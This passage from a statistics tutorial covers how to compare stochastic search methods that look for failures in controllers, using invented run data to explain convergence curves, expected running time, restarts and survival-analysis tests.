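The *standard deviation*, here 12.3, is a typical distance between a run and the mean. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, here 5.5. Only two of the five runs lie inside the standard-error band. If a tester made 500 runs and each of the five scores came up a hundred times, the band would shrink to between 8.5 and 9.5 and contain no runs, although the runs would vary as much as before. A reader who thinks a standard-error band shows the variation between runs will therefore believe that a method becomes more reliable when it is run more often.

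*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments with learning agents, recommends *tolerance intervals* for showing variation between runs. A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Its width settles at a fixed value as the number of runs grows, whereas the width of a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) compares average performance, so it plots 95% confidence intervals to show the uncertainty of the mean. It notes that the two kinds of band measure different things and that a paper may report both.

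In safety testing, the standard-deviation band can also wrongly suggest a failure. Its lower edge here is −3.3, which counts as a failure, although none of the five runs found one. Quantile bands stay within the range of the observed scores, but a band covering the middle half of the runs leaves out the one that ended at 31. With ten or twenty runs, it's often best to draw every curve as a thin line and the median as a thick one.

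Any band is an estimate and can be badly wrong with very few runs. The benchmark study *CRAX* (2026) trained learning agents 20 times on each of eight tasks and compared the confidence intervals from the first three runs with those from all 20. More runs should narrow the interval, but on two tasks it was wider with 20 runs because the first three happened to give similar results.

### Averages that match no run

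Suppose that nine runs each stay at a score of 20 until they find a much better region, then drop straight to 2. The first run drops at evaluation 10, the second at 20, and so on until the last drops at 90. The mean curve falls in nine small, equal steps and is at 10 after 50 evaluations. This looks like steady progress, but no run ever had a score between 2 and 20.

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in animal learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites the psychologist Estes's warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, averaging over a group hides how abruptly many animals go from novice to expert.

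The mean of the final results can mislead in the same way. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm on a standard control task where higher returns are better. The mean return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the mean described neither group.

The median curve has a milder version of this problem. Testers usually compute the median separately at each evaluation, so the curve may follow one run at the start and another at the end. They can instead rank the runs by average score over the whole budget and plot the middle run. When *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* did this for 50 runs, the chosen run's curve fluctuated much more than the mean curve.

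### Runs of unequal length and logarithmic axes

Many search methods stop at the first failure, so their curves end at different points. Suppose three runs have best-so-far values of 3, 8 and 10, where lower is better, giving a mean of 7. The first run then finds a failure and stops. If the tester averages only the runs still going, the mean rises to 9, and the method seems to get worse even though one of its runs has just succeeded.

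To avoid this, the tester can carry the last value of a successful run forward to the end of the budget. It also makes sense to replace negative values with zero first. Otherwise a method that continues after its first failure and reaches −15 will look better than one that stopped at −0.2, although both found a failure. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) builds this into its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for every failure.

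Carrying values forward is wrong for runs that ended because of a crash or a smaller budget, since those runs might have improved if they had continued. If one method had 100 evaluations per run and the other 200, the comparison has to end at 100.

The early part of a long run may not show what a short run would achieve, because some methods adjust to the share of the budget they have used. Simulated annealing, for example, often accepts fewer worse inputs as it nears the end of its budget. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, it still accepts many of them at evaluation 100, whereas with a budget of 100 it would accept few by then. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) therefore treats such a method as a different algorithm for each budget. A tester who wants to know how the method performs with 100 evaluations needs separate runs with that budget.

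On a logarithmic horizontal axis from 1 to 1,000, the second half of the budget takes up only a tenth of the width, so the plot emphasises early progress. A logarithmic vertical axis can't show zero or negative scores, which are the failures in safety testing. Averaging the logarithms of the scores and converting the result back also changes the mean. For the five final scores, this gives 5.2 instead of 9, while the median is 4 on either scale.

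### Fixed budget or fixed target

Testers can compare convergence curves in two ways. In a *fixed-budget* comparison, they choose a number of evaluations and compare the scores each method has reached by then, which means reading the graph along a vertical line. In a *fixed-target* comparison, they choose a score and compare how many evaluations each method needs to reach it, which means reading along a horizontal line. If one curve is lower throughout, both comparisons favour the same method, but many curves cross, and then the result can depend on the budget or target chosen.

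The following invented data show the median best-so-far values of two methods:

| Evaluations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher C | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Searcher D | 20 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

C is ahead with a budget of 20 or 40 evaluations, and D is ahead with 80 or 160. The fixed-target comparison also depends on the target chosen. C reaches a score of 8 within 20 evaluations, while D needs more than 40. But D reaches a score of 4 within 80 evaluations, and C doesn't reach it at all. Which method converges faster therefore depends on the budget or target, and a tester who chooses it after seeing the curves can make either method appear faster.

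Crossings are also common in real comparisons. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) compares two well-known optimisation methods on a set of mathematical test functions. On one of these functions, BFGS, which follows estimates of the slope, is ahead between 50 and about 3,200 evaluations, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, is ahead after that. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of text classifier, each tried with random settings. The simpler classifier has the better expected result with fewer than ten trials, and the more complex one does with more trials.

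A method can be optimal for one target and not for another. *Maximizing Drift is Not Optimal for Solving OneMax* (2019) studies a toy problem in which the goal is to turn every bit in a string into a one. The variant with the shortest expected time to reach all ones is not the fastest to reach easier targets, and it does not have the best expected score when the budget is too small for the search to finish.

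Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the results are easier to interpret. If C needs 20 evaluations to reach a target and D needs 60, C is three times as fast. If C scores 5 and D scores 1 after 160 evaluations, that doesn't show that D is five times as good, because the step from 5 to 1 may be easy or nearly impossible. Fixed-target results also don't depend on the scale of the scores. Replacing every score and the target by its square root doesn't change the number of evaluations needed. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* also argues against relying on score differences, but concludes that only the ranking of the methods at each moment is safe to use. Rankings avoid arbitrary scales, but they don't show whether a lead is tiny or huge.

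In safety testing, a score below zero is a failure, so zero is a natural target and the time to first failure is the fixed-target measure. However, some runs never find a failure. A fixed-budget comparison gives every run a value, but it can hide differences in speed if both methods find their failures long before the budget ends. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, describe a third option, which is to fix both the budget and the target and count the runs that succeed. In controller testing, this is the falsification rate.

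When there is no natural target score, a tester can compare methods at many scores. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), about the search method behind an optimisation service at Google, calculates the ratio between the numbers of evaluations two methods need to reach each of a series of scores, then takes the median of the logarithms of these ratios. The paper takes the scores from the average of the two methods' curves, because scores from Vizier's own curve would tell little when the other method is much faster or slower.

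The choice between mean and median also matters when reading times off a curve, because the time read off a mean curve can be far from the runs' average time. In the example of the nine sudden drops, the mean and median times to reach a score of 2 are both 50 evaluations. The median curve reaches 2 at evaluation 50, when more than half of the runs have done so, but the mean curve reaches it only at evaluation 90, when the slowest run does.

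### Areas and attainment functions

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the *area under the curve*, which avoids choosing a budget or a target. Dividing this area by the number of evaluations gives the average best-so-far value over the run. A smaller area means the method reached low scores earlier. Many papers instead measure the area above the curve, up to a fixed ceiling, so that a larger area is better.

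The area under the curve may not show whether a run found a failure. Suppose one run's best-so-far value is 6 for all 100 evaluations, and another's is 13 for the first 50 and −1 for the last 50. Both average 6, but only the second run found a failure. If the tester replaces negative values with zero, as recommended above for runs of unequal length, the second run's average rises to 6.5 and it looks worse than the first.

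The area also depends on the scale. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a common version for test functions whose lowest possible score is known. The error is the distance from that lowest score, limited to the range from 10⁻⁸ to 100, and each evaluation contributes

(2 − log₁₀ error) / 10

to an average that lies between 0 and 1. Every tenfold reduction of the error counts equally, so going from 100 to 10 is worth as much as going from 0.0001 to 0.00001. For a car that must stay below a speed limit, the second improvement would be meaningless. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* adds that putting different problems on a common scale requires their lowest and highest possible scores, and for a black-box target nobody knows these. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026)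 proposes an area with an adjustable setting that gives more weight to either rough or precise solutions. This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to make it.

The *empirical attainment function* keeps more of the information. For each number of evaluations *t* and each score *z*, it gives the share of runs that have reached *z* or lower by evaluation *t*. At the end of the five runs above, it is 0.6 for a score of 4, because three of the five runs reached 4 or lower, and 0.8 for a score of 10. Researchers usually draw it as a map, with evaluations on the horizontal axis, scores on the vertical axis and darker colours for larger shares. A vertical cut shows the distribution of scores at one budget, and a horizontal cut shows how the share of successful runs grows for one target. The line where the share reaches one half is the median convergence curve.

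López-Ibáñez and colleagues prove that the total volume under this function equals the average area above the runs' convergence curves. For example, with a ceiling of 40, the five scores lie 38, 37, 36, 35 and 9 below it. These distances average 31, which is the ceiling minus the mean score of 9. One bad run can therefore dominate the area, just as it can dominate the mean. A ceiling of 10 limits that run's effect, but then a run that ends at 11 counts the same as one that ends at 31.

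An older summary counts how many targets from a list the runs have reached at each budget. López-Ibáñez and colleagues show that this count approximates the attainment function, and that the list can affect the ranking. They ranked 211 algorithms on test functions with ten variables, once by the area from the full attainment function and once by the area from a list of targets. With five targets, turning one ranking into the other took 163 swaps of neighbouring algorithms. With 25 targets it took 49, but with 51 it took 65, so the position of the targets matters as well as their number.

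The attainment function does not show how the early and late parts of a run are connected. If two runs have best-so-far values of 10 and 20 halfway through and 2 and 8 at the end, the run that was behind may have stayed behind or overtaken the other. The attainment function is the same at both times in either case, but a tester deciding whether to abandon slow starters needs to know which happened. López-Ibáñez and colleagues mention an extension, the second-order attainment function, that records the share of runs that reach both points in a pair. The map also doesn't show the number of runs, so a share of 0.6 may come from three runs out of five or from 300 out of 500.

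### The best of several runs

The best-so-far value is the best result within one run. Papers also report the best result across several runs, so the word "best" alone is ambiguous.

The five final scores show how much the number of runs matters. Suppose a tester can make only *k* runs and keeps the lowest score. We can estimate that score by averaging the lowest score over every possible set of *k* runs from the five. For two runs there are ten pairs. The lower score is 2 in four of them, 3 in three, 4 in two and 5 in one, and it is never 31.

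| Runs (*k*) | Calculation | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 31) / 5 | 9 |
| 2 | (4×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 1×5) / 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (6×2 + 3×3 + 1×4) / 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | (4×2 + 1×3) / 5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2 / 1 | 2 |

With *n* scores sorted from lowest to highest, the score in place *j* is the best in a set of *k* runs if the other *k* − 1 runs all come from the *n* − *j* runs after it. Its weight in the average is therefore C(*n* − *j*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

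The same method has a "best result" of 9, 3 or 2, depending on how many times it is run. Another method that ends at 6 in every run would look better in a comparison of single runs and worse in a comparison of the best of two. A best result therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs behind it, and *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that papers on neural networks usually leave this number out. The best of five runs with 100 evaluations each takes 500 evaluations, so the fair comparison is with one run of 500 evaluations or with five such runs of the other method.

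Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, derived the table's calculation for maxima, to correct an earlier formula from *Show Your Work*. The earlier formula allows the same run to appear twice in a set. For two of the five runs it gives 4.2 instead of 3.0, mainly because it includes the impossible case of drawing the run of 31 twice. Tang and colleagues prove that, on average, this makes a method look worse than it is. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that being right on average is not enough. They drew small samples from 100 real trials of two text classifiers, and the corrected formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the earlier one, because its estimates vary more.

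In that test, *k* equalled the number of trials in the sample, so the corrected formula just returned the best result, as in the last row of the table. The reply is therefore also evidence against relying on a plain best result. An estimate of the best of three is far more reliable from thirty runs than from four, and with thirty runs the two formulas nearly agree.

Ivković and colleagues summarise a long-running dispute among researchers about whether to report best results. One side argued that papers should report the best result because users of a search method want it. Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, rejected this argument, and Ivković and colleagues agree that another laboratory can't reproduce a single best result. Ivković and colleagues recommend quantiles, which let readers calculate the chance of reaching a given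 score in several runs. If one run reaches a score of 4 or lower with probability 0.6, at least one of *n* runs does so with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84% for two runs and 94% for three. They also note that wide variation can be an advantage for a user who makes several runs and keeps the best, as in the comparison with the steady rival.

The calculation also gives a convergence curve for the random baseline. Under random sampling every evaluation is an independent draw, so the expected best of *k* draws is exactly the expected best-so-far value after *k* evaluations. A tester who has stored the scores of 1,000 random inputs can therefore compute a smooth baseline curve without running new simulations. Dodge and colleagues did this in *Show Your Work* with 50 random trials per classifier. The calculation doesn't work for methods that learn, because each of their evaluations depends on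 the earlier ones.

### When a low score does not lead to a failure

All these comparisons assume that a lower score is progress towards a failure, which may be false. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* states this only as an expected property of the score. Suppose that a car has a limiter that never lets it exceed 119.5, and that the requirement is to stay at or below 120. A good search method will quickly bring the score down to 0.5, and its convergence curve will look excellent, but there is no failure to find, so it will find no more failures than a method that stops at a score of 3.

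The score can also lead the search away from failures. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) warns that a score written by hand may concentrate the search in regions without failures. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate automatically derived scores. One of their example rules is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. The usual score at any moment is the larger of the two remaining margins. If the aircraft are 2,500 feet apart horizontally and 400 vertically, the margins are 2,000 and 300, and the score is 2,000. Reducing the vertical distance to 120 feet brings them closer to a near-collision, but the score stays at 2,000. Dividing each margin by the range of its variable would help, but the tester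 may not know the ranges.

The objection is strongest when no run finds a failure. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) says that such a search provides very little information, and small differences between positive scores add little to it. Scores are more useful when some runs succeed, because the tester can then check whether scores predict success. One way is to take all runs that have found no failure by half the budget, split them into a lower and a higher group by best-so-far value, and count how many in each group find a failure in the second half. If the lower group succeeds clearly more often, a lower curve is evidence of a better search on that problem. Otherwise, the tester should compare the methods on failures alone.

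## Time to the first failure when some runs find none

A run that finds no failure has no recorded time to first failure. If it stops after 100 evaluations, the tester knows only that finding a failure would have taken more than 100. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the same problem in cancer research, where some patients are still alive when a study closes, so their survival time is longer than the one recorded.

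In the invented data, each run had a budget of 100 evaluations. Searcher A had one censored run and Searcher B had four. A's nine successful runs found their first failure after 22, 31, 38, 44, 47, 53, 58, 66 and 79 evaluations, and B's six after 3, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15.

### Four summaries and two winners

| Summary | A | B | Ahead | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successful runs | 48.7 | 8.0 | B | How long a search takes if it succeeds within the budget |
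| Median over all runs | 50 | 13 | B | The time by which half of the runs have succeeded |
| Success rate | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 | A | The chance that a single run of 100 evaluations finds a failure |
| Expected running time | 59.8 | 74.7 | A | The average total spent if the tester restarts after every unsuccessful run |

The mean over successful runs is the most misleading of the four, because it leaves out the runs that went worst. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that by this measure the best algorithm would be one that makes a single random guess and stops, because its rare successes are very fast. A smaller budget also improves the mean. If A had only 50 evaluations per run, its mean would drop from 48.7 to 36.4 because its four slowest successes would no longer count.

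The same effect occurs with real tools. In the 2023 competition for controller testing, NNFal broke the 120 speed limit on the simulated car in two of its ten runs, after 1.5 simulations on average. FalCAuN succeeded in all ten runs but needed 130.1 simulations on average. Peltomäki and Porres, who reanalysed these data in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, warn that testers should always read the mean number of simulations together with the success rate.

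A tester could instead count each unsuccessful run as 100 evaluations and average over all ten runs. This gives 53.8 for A and 44.8 for B, but both figures are too low, since the unsuccessful runs would have needed more than 100. Some researchers therefore count an unsuccessful run as a multiple of the budget. If the multiple is ten, A averages 143.8 and B 404.8. The ranking depends on the multiple chosen, since B has the lower average only if an unsuccessful run counts as fewer than 130 evaluations.

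The median avoids this choice as long as more than half of the runs succeed, but it ignores how slow the slower half is. The textbook compares an algorithm that solves a problem very slowly in 51% of runs with one that solves it very quickly in 49%. The slow algorithm has the better median, although the fast one is more useful. One more failed run would leave B without a definite median. If the run that took 15 had found nothing, B's median would lie somewhere between 11 and an unknown number above 100.

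The right summary depends on how the tester will use the method. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) recommends the mean time only when there is no time limit. With a fixed limit, the relevant measure is the probability of finding a failure within that limit. A tester who has time for one run of 100 evaluations should choose A, while one who has time for only 20 should choose B, because A has never found a failure that early.

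### Expected running time

The expected running time combines speed and success rate in one number. Suppose a tester restarts a method from scratch after every unsuccessful run until one run finds a failure. Let *p* be the probability that a run succeeds, and *m* the average number of unsuccessful runs before the first success. With probability 1 − *p*, the first run is unsuccessful, and the tester is back at the beginning with one unsuccessful run already spent. Therefore

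*m* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*), which gives *m* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

The average total is then

expected running time = mean length of a successful run + (1 − *p*) / *p* × mean length of an unsuccessful run

For A, this is 48.7 + (0.1 / 0.9) × 100 = 59.8. For B, it is 8.0 + (0.4 / 0.6) × 100 = 74.7. Hansen and colleagues show that the formula reduces to the total number of evaluations divided by the number of successes when the observed success rate is used for *p*, which gives 538/9 for A and 448/6 for B.

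In *Greedy Restart Schedules*, Schäpermeier (2025) writes the same quantity as the average length of all runs divided by the success rate, which is 53.8 / 0.9 for A and 44.8 / 0.6 for B. B's runs are shorter on average, but the tester needs more of them to find a failure.

A similar measure, SP1, divides the mean length of successful runs by the success rate. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) notes that this assumes unsuccessful runs take as long as successful ones. For A, SP1 is 54.1, close to 59.8. For B, it is 13.3 instead of 74.7, because B's unsuccessful runs last more than twelve times as long as its successful ones.

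If no run succeeds, the expected running time has no finite estimate. Schäpermeier replaces it with a penalty of ten million evaluations per input variable. This makes it possible to average over many problems, but the average then depends heavily on the arbitrary size of the penalty.

The expected running time also depends on the budget. With 50 evaluations per run, the same data give 86.4 for A and 41.3 for B. B has the lower figure for every budget from 3 to 78 evaluations, and A has the lower figure from 79 to 100. Hansen and colleagues say that this dependence is a disadvantage if the stopping rule is a trivial detail, but an advantage if it is a relevant part of the method. If the tester set the budget only for the comparison, the figure may not reflect how the method performs in practice, where its developers might stop it much earlier.

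Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. If just one of B's four empty runs had found a failure at evaluation 15, B's expected running time would be 363/7 = 51.9, and B would be ahead of A. Even extreme differences can be due to chance. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level, although only one of the methods then has a finite expected running time.

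### When restarting helps

All of B's successes came within 15 evaluations, and the rest of the budget in its empty runs was wasted. If the tester stopped B after 20 evaluations and restarted it, the six successes would remain and each empty run would use only 20 evaluations:

(48 + 4 × 20) / 6 = 128 / 6 = 21.3

This is less than a third of B's original figure and far below A's. With the same cutoff, A would never find a failure. A's best cutoff in these data is 79, which lowers its figure only from 59.8 to 57.4.

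A restart helps if the chance of finding a failure falls during a run because the method gets stuck, as seems to happen with B. If the chance rises as the method learns, as it seems to for A, a restart throws away progress. In random sampling, every evaluation has the same chance of finding a failure, so a restart makes no difference.

Restarts help if the median time is less than half the mean, a simple check given in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017). A tester who restarts at the median succeeds in half of the attempts and so needs two attempts on average, each no longer than the median. The expected total is therefore at most twice the median. For B, that bound is 26 evaluations. The mean without restarts must be at least 44.8, which is the average when each run that found no failure is counted as 100 evaluations.

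An algorithm can pass such a check and still gain little from restarts. Researchers have found that the running times of several evolutionary algorithms follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Lorenz proves that restarting at some cutoff always helps with this distribution, but the gain is marginal unless the times vary widely. A badly chosen cutoff can be much worse than not restarting.

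Testers who know nothing about the distribution can use *Luby's strategy*, which mixes many short runs with a few long ones. The run lengths follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplied by a basic length. According to Lorenz, its expected running time is at most a logarithmic factor longer than that of the best possible strategy. That factor can still add a lot of time when each evaluation takes 13 minutes.

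Restarts can change which of two algorithms is faster. Hoos and Stützle compared two algorithms that look for values that make a logical formula true. One got stuck and succeeded in only about 9% of runs, however long they lasted. The other kept improving and overtook it after about 120 steps. But when Hoos and Stützle restarted the first algorithm every 57 steps, it became about 24% faster than the second.

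The same trade-off applies to the length of a single random test. Andrews and colleagues show that, when the total number of operations is fixed, doubling the length of each test increases the expected number of failing tests only if it more than doubles the chance that a test fails. In one example, a random attacker tries to break a login protocol by recombining messages it has overheard. Tests of 50 operations worked best, because in longer tests the attacker had too many old messages to choose from.

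A restart can also have drawbacks that a count of evaluations after the start doesn't show. Peltomäki and Porres's search method, OGAN, trains neural networks on earlier results and uses random sampling for its first 75 simulations. With a restart cutoff below 75 simulations, it would never get beyond random sampling.

### Why a cutoff needs new runs

B's figure of 21.3 is too optimistic, because the cutoff of 20 was chosen by looking at the same ten runs. In another ten runs, B might well find a failure at evaluation 25 or succeed less often in the first 20. Trying every cutoff would lower the figure further, since restarting B after 8 evaluations gives 70/4 = 17.5.

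Random sampling shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose it needs 100 evaluations on average to find a failure. No cutoff can change that average, because every evaluation has the same chance of success. But if a tester makes ten runs, each continuing until it finds a failure, and picks the cutoff with the lowest expected running time estimated from those runs, that estimate will on average be little more than half the true value. The tester would wrongly conclude that restarts nearly double the speed.

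This problem arose in research on genetic programming, which uses evolutionary search to write programs. The standard measure of effort in that field is based on the most favourable run length in the data. *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers* (Noori, Valiante and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this measure underestimates the true effort, and by more when there are fewer runs.

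The remedy is to choose the cutoff on one set of runs and measure the expected running time on another. For B, this would mean at least ten new runs with a cutoff of 20. Schäpermeier similarly built restart schedules on 500 variants of each test function and tested them on 15 others. In a stricter test, he left out a whole function when building the schedule, then tested the schedule on that function.

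Mixing easy and hard problems in the data can also make a cutoff look useful when it isn't. Hoos and Stützle ran one algorithm on 100 random formulas. On any single formula, the chance of success was roughly constant from step to step, so restarts could not help. But when they averaged over all the formulas, a cutoff of about 750 steps looked optimal, because most of the early successes came from easy formulas and most of the late ones from hard formulas. Using that cutoff would have moved effort from the hard formulas to the easy ones.

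Switching methods can work better than restarting the same one when there is a mix of problems. In an invented example from Schäpermeier, two algorithms use 10 evaluations per run. One succeeds in 20% of runs on problem 1 and 5% on problem 2, and the other has these rates reversed. Restarting either algorithm alone takes an expected 50 evaluations on one problem and 200 on the other, an average of 125. Alternating between them takes an expected 75 on one and 81.25 on the other, an average of about 78, and the tester doesn't need to know which problem they are facing.

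### How many repeats a tester needs

The expected running time is an average, and an unlucky tester may need much more. To plan for this, suppose that each run succeeds with probability *p*. The probability that *K* independent runs all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. If this probability is to be at least *c*, then

(1 − *p*)ᴷ ≤ 1 − *c*

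Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

*K* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, A needs ln 0.01 / ln 0.1 = 2 runs, or up to 200 evaluations. B needs 5.03 runs, which the tester rounds up to 6. These take up to 600 evaluations with the full budget, or up to 120 with the cutoff of 20. Noori and colleagues call many short runs with a low success rate *fail-fast*, which suits B in these data, and a few long runs with a high success rate *patient*, which suits A.

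The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the tester knows this chance. The second assumption is often false when the success rate is an average over several problems. Suppose a method always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 7 runs. But on a new problem the chance is 50%, no matter how often the tester repeats the search.

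The third assumption is never quite true, because *p* is an estimate. By the usual exact calculation, B's six successes in ten are compatible with true success rates from about 26% to 88%. B would need 16 runs at 26% and 3 at 88%. Over this range, a plan based on the estimate of 6 runs could have up to 10 too few or 3 too many. In simulations by Noori and colleagues, estimating the required number of repeats to within roughly 10% took about 5,000 runs when the true success rate was 10%.

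### Run-time distributions

A tester can avoid choosing a single summary by plotting the *run-time distribution*, which is the share of runs that have found a failure after each number of evaluations. The curve rises by one step when a run finds its first failure, so with ten runs each step is 0.1. Unsuccessful runs add no step but still count in the total, so the curve levels off at the success rate.

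B's curve rises at evaluations 3, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 and then stays at 0.6. A's curve stays at zero until evaluation 22 and reaches 0.9 at evaluation 79. The two curves meet at evaluation 53, when each method has succeeded in six runs, and A is ahead from evaluation 58.

All the summaries in the first table can be read or calculated from these curves. The success rate is the height at the right-hand end, and the median is where the curve passes one half. If one method's curve were above the other's throughout, that method would be better for every budget, and statisticians would say it *dominates* the other. A's and B's curves cross, so neither dominates.

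The mean is much less informative than the plot. Hoos and Stützle give the example of an algorithm whose running time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds. A tester who knows only the mean must run it for 10,000 seconds to guarantee a 99% chance of success. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the chance of success is constant over time reduces it to 460. The plot requires no extra measurements, since the tester has to record the individual times anyway to calculate the mean.

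In the textbook's graph, one algorithm is ahead of a slower but more reliable one for the first 60 steps and then falls behind. The faster algorithm finds most of its solutions in the first four or five steps, and when restarted after five steps it performs better than all the other algorithms on that problem.

### The Kaplan–Meier survival curve

A *survival curve* is the same plot turned upside down, showing the share of runs that have not yet found a failure. In medicine, where the event is usually a death or a relapse, a higher curve is better, but in a search for failures, a curve that falls early and far is better.

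If all runs have the same budget, the survival curve is one minus the run-time distribution. The curve is harder to draw when runs end at different times for reasons unrelated to the search. Suppose a power cut had stopped A's run of 58 at evaluation 40. Counting the run as unsuccessful could understate A's success rate, because the run might have succeeded later, but leaving it out would discard the information that it found nothing in 40 evaluations.

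The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses each run for as long as the tester observed it. Whenever a run finds a failure, the tester counts how many runs were still searching just before, calculates the share of them that continued without a failure, and multiplies the previous estimate by this share:

| Evaluation | Runs still searching | Share that continue | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
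| 31 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.800 |
| 38 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.700 |
| 40 (power cut) | 7 | no change | 0.700 |
| 44 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.583 |
| 47 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.467 |
| 53 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.350 |
| 66 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.233 |
| 79 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.117 |

The power cut removes one run from the count without lowering the curve, so each later success lowers the curve by more. The estimated success rate within 100 evaluations is 1 − 0.117 = 0.883, or 88.3%. Counting the interrupted run as unsuccessful would have given 80%.

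The method works only if the reason a run stopped early is unrelated to when it would have found a failure. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a drug trial because their condition is getting worse, which makes the remaining patients look healthier than the whole group. Testers would make the same mistake if they stopped runs that looked hopeless and treated them like runs lost to a power cut. Crashes can also cause this problem if extreme inputs make both the simulator crash and the target fail, because the crashed runs may have been the ones closest to finding a failure.

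A fixed budget does not cause this problem, because it ends every run at the same point. But the curve is undefined beyond that point, so nobody can tell from these data whether B's four runs that found no failure would have found one by evaluation 200.

### The log-rank test and crossing curves

The standard way to compare two survival curves is the *log-rank test*. Each time a run finds a failure, the test compares the method that run used with what we would expect if the two methods were equally good. If they were, every run still searching would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

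At evaluation 3, when B has its first success, ten runs of each method are still searching, so the expected number of successes for A at that moment is 10/20 = 0.5. At evaluation 22, ten runs of A and four of B are left, and the expected number for A is 10/14 = 0.71. Adding up these numbers over all 15 successes gives 8.59 for A and 6.41 for B. The actual numbers are 9 and 6. The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the two methods:

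(9 − 8.59)² / 8.59 + (6 − 6.41)² / 6.41 = 0.046

If the methods did not differ, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value of 0.046 gives a p-value of about 0.83. The test therefore does not detect a difference between two methods that behave completely differently.

The log-rank test misses the difference because early and late results cancel out. A has 3.46 fewer successes than expected during the first 15 evaluations and 3.87 more after that, a net surplus of only 0.41. If the tester had decided in advance to compare only the first 20 evaluations, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.004. Picking that limit after seeing the curves would not be legitimate. *Crossing survival curves*, a review of alternatives to the log-rank test, also calls the choice of a splitting point problematic.

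The log-rank test works best under *proportional hazards*, meaning that one method's chance of success at each moment is a fixed multiple of the other's. The review explains that curves usually cross because the times in one group vary more than in the other. Search methods that either succeed quickly or get stuck produce this pattern. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a count of 175 medical studies. The curves crossed in 47% of them, and 70% of those still used the log-rank test.

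Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, reconstructed the data of 18 cancer trials with crossing curves and applied eleven tests. The log-rank test found no significant difference in any of the trials, while the most successful alternative found significant differences in eight. This comparison favours the alternatives, because a non-significant log-rank test was a condition for including 15 of the 18 trials. Simulations give better evidence, since the researchers know the true difference. In the simulations in *Beyond Bonferroni*, the log-rank test detected differences best under proportional hazards but did drastically worse when the curves crossed.

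The alternative that found eight differences combines several versions of the log-rank test that weight early and late results differently. Testers can also compare the average number of evaluations used up to a chosen limit, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. With a limit of 100, this average is 53.8 for A and 44.8 for B, as calculated earlier. It is easy to interpret, but two very different curves can have the same area. Dormuth and colleagues advise against testing for proportional hazards before choosing a test, and recommend starting with one that works whether or not the hazards are proportional. For A and B, a small p-value from such a test would show that the curves differ, but the tester would still have to decide which budget matters.

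### Survival analysis in controller testing

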